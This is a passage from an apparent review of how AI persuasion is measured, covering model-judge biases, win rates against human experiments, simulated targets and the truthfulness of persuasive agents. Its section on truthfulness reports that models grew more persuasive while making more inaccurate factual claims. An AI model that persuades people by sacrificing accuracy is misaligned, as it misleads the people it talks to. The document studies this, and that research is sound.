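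### Debaters as judges of their own debates

Deciding the winner by concession relies on debaters noticing when they are losing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested whether language models notice this. They ran 60 debates among ten models and asked each debater after every speech to privately estimate its chance of winning.

The two debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to 100%, for an average of 50%. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both debaters put their chances at 75% or more. Models that debated copies of themselves, and knew that their chance was exactly 50%, still raised their estimates from 50.0% to 57.1% on average. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which college debaters were also overconfident, giving themselves a 65% chance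 on average.

If asked who won, both debaters would therefore often name themselves. A debater that grows more confident as it hears objections also has little reason to concede, so a contest that ends only when one side concedes may reward overconfidence.

### How readers can disagree and still produce a stable ranking

The readers who compared PERSUASIO excerpts often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.188, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But a ranking built from left-leaning readers' judgments reversed only 3% of the pairs in the overall ranking, and one built from right-leaning readers' judgments reversed 11%.

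Both results are possible because a ranking averages many votes. Suppose 60% of readers find agent A more persuasive than agent B. Two readers chosen at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely above chance. But if 42 readers vote, as they did for each pair of debaters in this study, more of them will choose A than B about 88% of the time. Each debater's rank also depends on comparisons with 21 opponents, or 882 judgements in all. Over that many votes, personal tastes largely cancel out, so even a small preference shared by most readers affects the ranking.

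The subgroup figures make the ranking look somewhat more stable than it is. Left-leaning readers supplied about half of the judgements, so their ranking was bound to resemble the overall one. Splitting the readers at random and comparing the two halves would be a fairer check. Even a stable ranking can mislead, because if most readers prefer polished writing, that preference affects the ranking in the same way as a preference for good arguments.

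The effect of a judge's mistakes also depends on the size of the gap between the agents being compared. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs but differed in which pairs they got wrong. Their mistakes did little harm to the ranking when the two agents were nearly equal but damaged it badly when they were clearly unequal.

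They found a similar pattern when small language models compared school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of pairs, while GPT-5.4 nano did so for 78%. The two models' rankings were about equally close to the teachers', with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma was much more consistent on the most unequal pairs (46%) than on the closest ones (9%).

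An inconsistent judge can therefore still rank agents well if they vary widely in persuasiveness. This is little help to a team comparing this month's agent with last month's, because those two are probably similarly persuasive.

### How well model judges match people

People's disagreements also limit how closely any model can match them. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people comparing the persuasiveness of arguments agreed 56% of the time, while a model judge matched the majority 72% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly, because a majority is easier to match than one person. If two people agree 56% of the time on which of two arguments is more persuasive, one person picks the more popular argument about two-thirds of the time at most. The model therefore predicted the majority's choice about as well as a single reader would, or slightly better.

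Experts disagree as well. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared arguments that different models had written for the same side of a case, and they agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both graduates and the model judges rated GPT-5.1 highest, so comparing only the top places would have missed their disagreement about last place. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last.

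Judging which argument seems more persuasive also differs from predicting whether an argument will change someone's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested that prediction with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each containing one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models took the poster's role, read each reply separately and decided whether it changed their view.

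The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their agreement with the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. They agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters.

Changing the instructions almost reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's errors. When it played the poster, it wrongly accepted an unsuccessful reply in 37.6% of its verdicts and wrongly rejected a successful one in 8.0%. When it acted as an observer predicting the poster's reaction, those rates were 8.6% and 38.2%. All eight models were harder to convince as observers. A team that uses one model as both the simulated target and the judge of success could therefore get very different results from the same replies.

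These low scores don't all reflect faults in the models, because each label records how one person reacted to one reply, and another person might have reacted differently. Some unmarked replies may also have changed the poster's view later in the conversation. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well other people could predict the posters' reactions, so it isn't clear how much better a model could do. But their result is consistent with wider evidence from Dementaviciute and colleagues, who report that automated methods agree strongly with people when scoring arguments but less reliably when measuring changes in belief or behavior.

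### Position, length and style

Model judges also respond to features that have little to do with the argument, such as the order of the answers. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), three model judges chose the first of two chat answers 61% to 66% of the time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, reversed the order of answers in a test of how well models follow instructions. The reversal changed 32% of verdicts by the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% of verdicts by the stronger MiniMax models.

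Position bias also varies with the criterion being judged. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, the judges favored the first answer on every criterion, but much more for relevance than for naturalness. Judging each pair in both orders, as Nozue and colleagues did, keeps this bias from favoring either agent.

Swapping the order of the replies doesn't correct for a judge's preference for longer ones. When Yang and colleagues padded answers with harmless filler, their measure of bias was 55% for the smallest judge and about 13% for the MiniMax models. The preference can be strong when a judge sees little other difference between answers. When judges in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* scored two answers almost equally, they chose the longer one 55% to 81% of the time, depending on the judge.

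However, people prefer longer replies too. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compared spoken conversations, the measured preference for length was 12.9 points for people and 17.3 for model judges. On ChangeMyView, longer replies were more likely to change posters' minds, perhaps because they contained more reasons. A judge's preference for length is therefore a problem for a persuasion test when it differs from that of the people the agent is meant to persuade. In *PRIMEAPE*, which measured this difference directly, GPT-4o mini favored longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favored them about two points less.

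Style can also affect people and models differently. On ChangeMyView, replies that relied only on emotion changed the poster's view 42% of the time, but the models accepted only 24% of them on average. Only about 60 replies were of this kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility were far more common, and the models accepted 66% of them, compared with 57% for people. Posters responded better to replies that introduced new material, while the models responded better to replies that stayed close to the original post.

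These differences could change who wins the contest over Dana's $2. Agent B's appeal about suffering children might work better on real donors than a model judge would predict. A team that kept revising its agent to score higher with that judge could then make it less persuasive to people. Similarly, PersuGPT's falling win rate may partly reflect the loss of a style that its judge rated highly.

Some judges also favor models from their own company. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared five judges with people who had voted on the same chat answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored Google's models about 16 percentage points higher than the voters did, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's models about 10 points higher. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them about 10 points lower than the voters did, so a judge's maker doesn't reliably predict its bias. Such bias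 matters less when the tested agent and the baseline run on the same model, as in Nozue and colleagues' study.

### What a second judge can show

A common check is to have another model judge the same dialogues. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) did this in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* for DeepDebater, which competes in a style of debate popular in American schools. In 20 debates against human-written cases, its win rate was 85% with Gemini as the judge, 80% with Claude and 83% with GPT-4.1.

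The similar figures suggest that the result does not depend on which of the three models judges. But one verdict for each of 20 debates would give a multiple of 5%, so 83% can't have been calculated that way. DeepDebater also ran on GPT-4.1 mini, which is closely related to one of the judges. Five experienced coaches rated the quality of parts of its cases at 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for parts written by people. But no people judged the complete debates, so it is unknown whether human judges would have picked the same winners as the three models.

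To test how much this kind of agreement matters, Han and Kim had their five judges compare 4,000 pairs of chat answers from nine systems, then ranked the systems by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes. The two best judges each put only two of the 36 pairs of systems in the opposite order from the voters. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a kappa of only 0.30 with individual votes, so this is another case of a judge ranking systems well while often disagreeing with people on single comparisons. The worst judge, GPT-6 Luna, reversed 15 pairs, but its reasoning was turned off, which may have made it less accurate.

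Voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems. Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each matched the voters on 22 pairs and got the same one wrong, so combining them changed nothing. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and matched the voters on only seven. Accepting Luna's conclusions only when Haiku agreed gave answers for eight pairs, seven of which matched the voters, and left the other 15 without an answer.

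A second judge can reveal a poor one, but agreement between them doesn't prove that either is good. Asking the same judge several times is even less useful. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model tended to make the same mistakes each time.

Six model judges can all make the same mistake. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) analyzed a 2025 contest in which systems had to debate a user. Human annotators checked whether each reply was sufficiently informative, truthful and supported by evidence, relevant, and clear. In one exchange, the user argued that the Earth is round, and the system gave more evidence for this instead of opposing the user. The annotators failed the reply on all four criteria, but all six model judges passed it on all four.

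The gap between the model judges and the annotators was widest for truth and evidence. On this criterion, the annotators passed about 24% of all replies but only 15% to 18% of those that a model judge passed, so choosing replies at random would have matched the annotators better. All six of the team's systems beat the contest's simple baseline on the judges' averaged scores, but only two did in the annotators' overall results.

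The instructions may explain part of this failure. The judges saw the topic, the argument and the reply, but not the evidence the system had retrieved, so they could not check whether that evidence supported the reply. Adding more models with the same instructions would not fix this. Judges from the same company were also especially similar, with average correlations of 0.84 between two Claude models and 0.77 between two GPT models.

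Han and Kim recommend using a small set of human verdicts to choose a suitable model as judge. For an agent that asks for donations, a team could have several potential donors compare each of a few dozen pairs of dialogues, then choose the model that agrees most often with the majority. Each pair needs several people because one person's vote is a poor guide to what others would choose. The team should also give the model everything the donors saw, and repeat the comparison with human verdicts when it changes the model or its instructions.

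## Does a higher win rate mean more people are persuaded?

If agent A beats agent B in the contest over Dana's $2, the win could mean that A sounded more persuasive to someone reading the dialogues, that Dana came to view the charity more favorably, that she gave more money, or that A made the more truthful case. One of these can happen without the others. For example, Dana may donate because A invented a figure.

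A judge's verdict can differ from the target's response because the judge sees only the text, while the target is also influenced by other things, such as their opinion of the speaker. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, it persuaded them less if they saw it as politically biased. A judge who doesn't share that distrust could rate the same messages highly. Targets also start from different views, while a judge usually gives one verdict for all of them.

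### Why a win rate has no size

A win rate measures how often one agent does better than another, but not by how much. Suppose A raises willingness to donate by an average of 5 points more than B, on a scale from 0 to 100. If individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each target who talked to A is paired with one who talked to B, A does better in 57% of pairs. If the standard deviation is 5 points, A does better in 76%. These percentages would be the same if A lowered willingness by an average of 1 point and B lowered it by 6.

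A tie also doesn't show how many people were persuaded. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined studies comparing language models with human persuaders and found no significant overall difference, with an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations. The gap would be the same whether both kinds of persuader had changed many minds or none.

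To measure an absolute effect, researchers need a control group of people whom nobody tries to persuade. A fixed baseline agent can't replace that group, because it tries to persuade people too.

In an experiment reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to a quiz of ten questions, each with two options. A control group of 180 took the quiz alone. The others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for.

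Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude was more successful, but working out how many answers it changed requires a comparison with the control group.

| Who tried to persuade the quiz taker | Correct answers when arguing for the right option | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
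| Nobody (control group) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone chose the right option 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8% of the time. When Claude argued for the right option, 82.4% of answers matched it, an increase of 12.2 percentage points. When Claude argued for the wrong option, 44.9% matched it, an increase of 15.1 points. Its misleading arguments therefore had at least as large an effect, even though fewer answers agreed with them.

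Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly one point with each question, mainly because people increasingly resisted Claude's arguments for wrong answers. A test with one short dialogue per target would have missed this decline. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no clear overall lead over the same human persuaders.

### AI against expert human persuaders

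Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a larger comparison with 6,923 targets and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. The control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

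The human persuaders included the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The best persuaders in these groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Conversations | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
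|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 1,108 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top tournament performers | 993 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 1,030 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 1,081 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 975 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The coached debaters had practiced against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. They still lost to it, but they tied with a slowed-down version that wrote about 55 words per message instead of 294 and waited about a minute and a half before replying. The difference between them was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. A contest would record only the tie, but comparison with the control group shows that both sides moved people by nearly ten points.

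The slower version also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the normal one. Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims changed attitudes more. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

Averages can also hide how many people changed sides. Among those who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

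When the researchers contacted the targets again five to ten months later, 2,782 people re-rated the policies. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points, so it would have won a contest held on either date, even though about 85% of its effect had disappeared by the second.

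### From changed views to actions

In a final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, each target could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was therefore about three times as large, a ratio that can't be calculated without a control group.

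The AI's advantage also depends on how success is measured. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect from either persuader.

In that study, the AI was better than people at changing both attitudes and behavior. But the AI that changes attitudes most may not change behavior most. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), with 14,779 people in the UK and eight real petitions. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who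 signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition also won the most signatures. They found almost no correlation across 15 combinations of model and conversation type (0.05) or across eight persuasion strategies (0.18). These figures are imprecise because so few versions were compared. The 95% interval for the 15 combinations runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

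Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support, but it raised signatures the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised them the most, by 23.7 points. This may be partly because support rose mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

A team that wants patients to attend a vaccination appointment should measure attendance, because the agent that is best at answering skeptics' doubts may not be the best at getting willing patients to book.

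### Whether the winning argument is true

An agent can also persuade more people by becoming less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. They used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

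The March 2025 version of GPT-4o changed attitudes by 11.8 points compared with the control group, and the August 2024 version by 8.6. But the newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. If the older version were the fixed baseline, a contest that counted only changed minds would rate the newer version as an improvement.

Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to focus on facts and evidence, which raised their average persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with those instructions, compared with 78% with other instructions.

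False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it did not persuade more people. More likely, models that make more claims are both more persuasive and less accurate.

People are poor at noticing when a persuader makes inaccurate claims. In the study of expert persuaders, the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the speaker had lied or made things up. A debate opponent may expose a false claim, but in an ordinary persuasive conversation no one is assigned to do that. To find out whether an agent argues truthfully, a team has to check its claims separately.

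About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on attitudes remained after a month. Opinions of election candidates may be harder to change. In experiments before the 2024 US presidential election, conversations of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect may differ in a real campaign.

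### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

Many teams rely on automated tests instead. If those tests all measured one general ability to persuade, they should rank models in a similar order. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this by running nine published tests on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1.

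Within each test, every model faced the same scenarios, and the same target if the test needed one. GPT-4o was the judge in the three tests that used a judge. The table gives rank correlations for how closely each test's ranking matched the average ranking from the other eight, and how closely it matched the models' general capability. The researchers measured capability with one test of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions.

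| Test | The persuader's task | What the score measures | Match with the other tests | Match with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Explain why one argument is better than another | Win rate against a saved GPT-4 text, with ties as half a win | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intention | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Change in the target's rating | 0.59 | 0.90 |
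| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Rating by a model trained on human choices | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Make the target say a secret word | Share of games won | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a resistant target into something harmless | Judge's rating of the attempt | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a group | Change in the others' answers | 0.39 | not reported |
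| MakeMePay | Pose as a con artist and ask for money | Average dollars given | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write evidence for a false answer | Share of false answers accepted | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Seven models each came first on at least one test. Excluding Mislead Debate, whose results were too unreliable, the average correlation between two tests was 0.25. Correcting for random variation in the scores raised the average only to 0.29, so that variation explains little of the low correlation.

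Part of the disagreement came from models being unwilling to do some tasks. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Excluding these attempts still misses indirect refusals. In the False Claim test, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of the paragraphs it wrote corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it did support the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A low score may therefore reflect unwillingness rather than inability, as with the refused MakeMeSay games.

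General capability explains part of the agreement that did exist. When the researchers controlled for it, the average correlation between the rankings fell to 0.15. The Subjective Opinion test ranked the models almost exactly as the capability tests did, so it may add little information about persuasion in particular.

The most relevant test for contests with a fixed baseline is Rationale. Each model wrote a case for choosing one of two arguments, and GPT-4o judged it against GPT-4's saved text in both orders. Rationale's ranking of the models was the closest to the average of the other eight tests, and it barely changed when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge instead. GPT-4o also agreed with 77% of the available human verdicts on such texts. These results are good evidence that a win rate can be repeatable, but weaker evidence that it measures persuasion, because the other eight tests are also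 automated and none of the nine scores in this study came from a person changing their mind.

The comparison covered only fifteen models, so the 95% interval for the average correlation runs from 0.00 to 0.50, and agreement could be absent or moderate. The average was 0.00 among the five most advanced models, but five similar models are hard to rank consistently on any test. The researchers also had to change the published tests to fit a common set-up. They limited message length in Mislead Debate, and removing that limit produced a very different ranking. However, using one target and one judge throughout should have made the tests agree more, so the original versions might disagree even more than these did.

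### Do simulated targets change their minds as people do?

A win against a simulated target is useful evidence about people only if the target responds as a person would. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this for individual people in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after showing them three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models then each simulated every participant, using that person's starting view, background and personality.

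Five of the six models showed no significant bias towards either side in the final views. But all six made large errors for individual people, averaging 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models also changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. A contest that counts any movement as a success could therefore record too many successes, while one that requires a complete change of mind could record too few.

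None of the models could predict which comments people would find more convincing, which is a more serious problem for comparing persuaders. A simulated target can change its view by about the right amount on average and still be persuaded more by the agent that people would find less convincing. The target also needs a realistic starting view. When the models had to infer that view from a person's background and personality, they also failed to predict the person's final view.

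Chen and colleagues compared models with people on the ChangeMyView forum and found that confident wording made replies more persuasive to people but not to models. A longer original post made both harder to persuade, but the effect was over three times as strong for the models. Simulated targets with long, detailed opinions may therefore be hard to persuade partly because their instructions are long.

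In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people talked to GPT-5 and reported their belief in a claim after each of its messages. Broadly, about half hardly changed their belief, while the rest changed it a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back.

The researchers then compared three simulated targets. The first was an ordinary language model playing a person. The second was the same kind of model with a list of related beliefs in its instructions. The third kept its beliefs in a Bayesian network, which links beliefs and gives each one a probability. After every message, a program identified the separate arguments, updated the probabilities by fixed rules, and had a language model write a reply that matched the new beliefs.

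To test these targets, the researchers created a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. It moved the two targets without a working network further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one dialogue about internet censorship, GPT-5 left the ordinary target's belief at about 3%, while the bad persuader raised it to 92%.

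The choice of target had a large effect on the ranking of persuaders. The researchers tested the bad persuader and five advanced models, each in 405 dialogues with each target. The bad persuader came second of six with the ordinary target, first with the target given a list of beliefs, and last with the Bayesian network. A team that used either of the first two targets could have concluded that repeating a claim works better than arguing for it.

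It is less certain that the Bayesian target behaves like a person. Its dialogues scored 81 out of 100 for being human-like, compared with 80 for real people's and 65 for the ordinary target's, but those scores came from another model, GPT-5.4. When the researchers tried to reproduce real people's final beliefs, the Bayesian target was hardly more accurate than the ordinary one, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested this on only one claim and regard it as a pilot result. They also used only GPT-5 to persuade people, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the bad persuader, although it seems very unlikely that repetition alone would persuade people better than GPT-5.

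Any team with a simulated target can easily check it by running a bad persuader of this kind against it. If the bad persuader scores well, the target is unsuitable for comparing persuaders. A better check is to repeat part of the test with people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) did this, using the same persuasion game first with a programmed target and then with human ones.

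### What win rates are good for

Win rates cost much less to measure than effects on people. In the study of expert persuaders, the targets earned about £12 an hour, and their conversations on political issues typically lasted 14 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 conversations cost about £2,800 for the targets' conversation time alone. A contest of 1,000 single replies judged by a model needs no human participants, and a team can repeat it on the same scenarios whenever it changes its agent.

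Small improvements are also hard to detect in people's attitudes. After coaching, the elite debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their measured effect on attitudes rose by 1.0 point. The 95% interval for that increase ran from −0.5 to 2.5 points, even with more than 1,000 conversations each before and after coaching. Reliably detecting a true improvement of one point would take four to five times as many conversations. A judge comparing the messages side by side would probably notice the additional claims after far fewer.

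That sensitivity is useful when a team is developing an agent. Win rates can show whether a new version writes better or worse replies than the last one, and which few of many versions are worth testing with people. They suit these uses because the team is comparing similar agents on one task, and a mistake usually leads only to another round of testing.

The judge may notice a difference that has no effect on the target. Before a charity predicts its income from a new agent, or a company decides that a model is not dangerously persuasive, it needs evidence on the people and behavior it cares about. The charity, for example, needs to let some donors talk to the new agent, some to the old one and some to neither, then compare how much they give.
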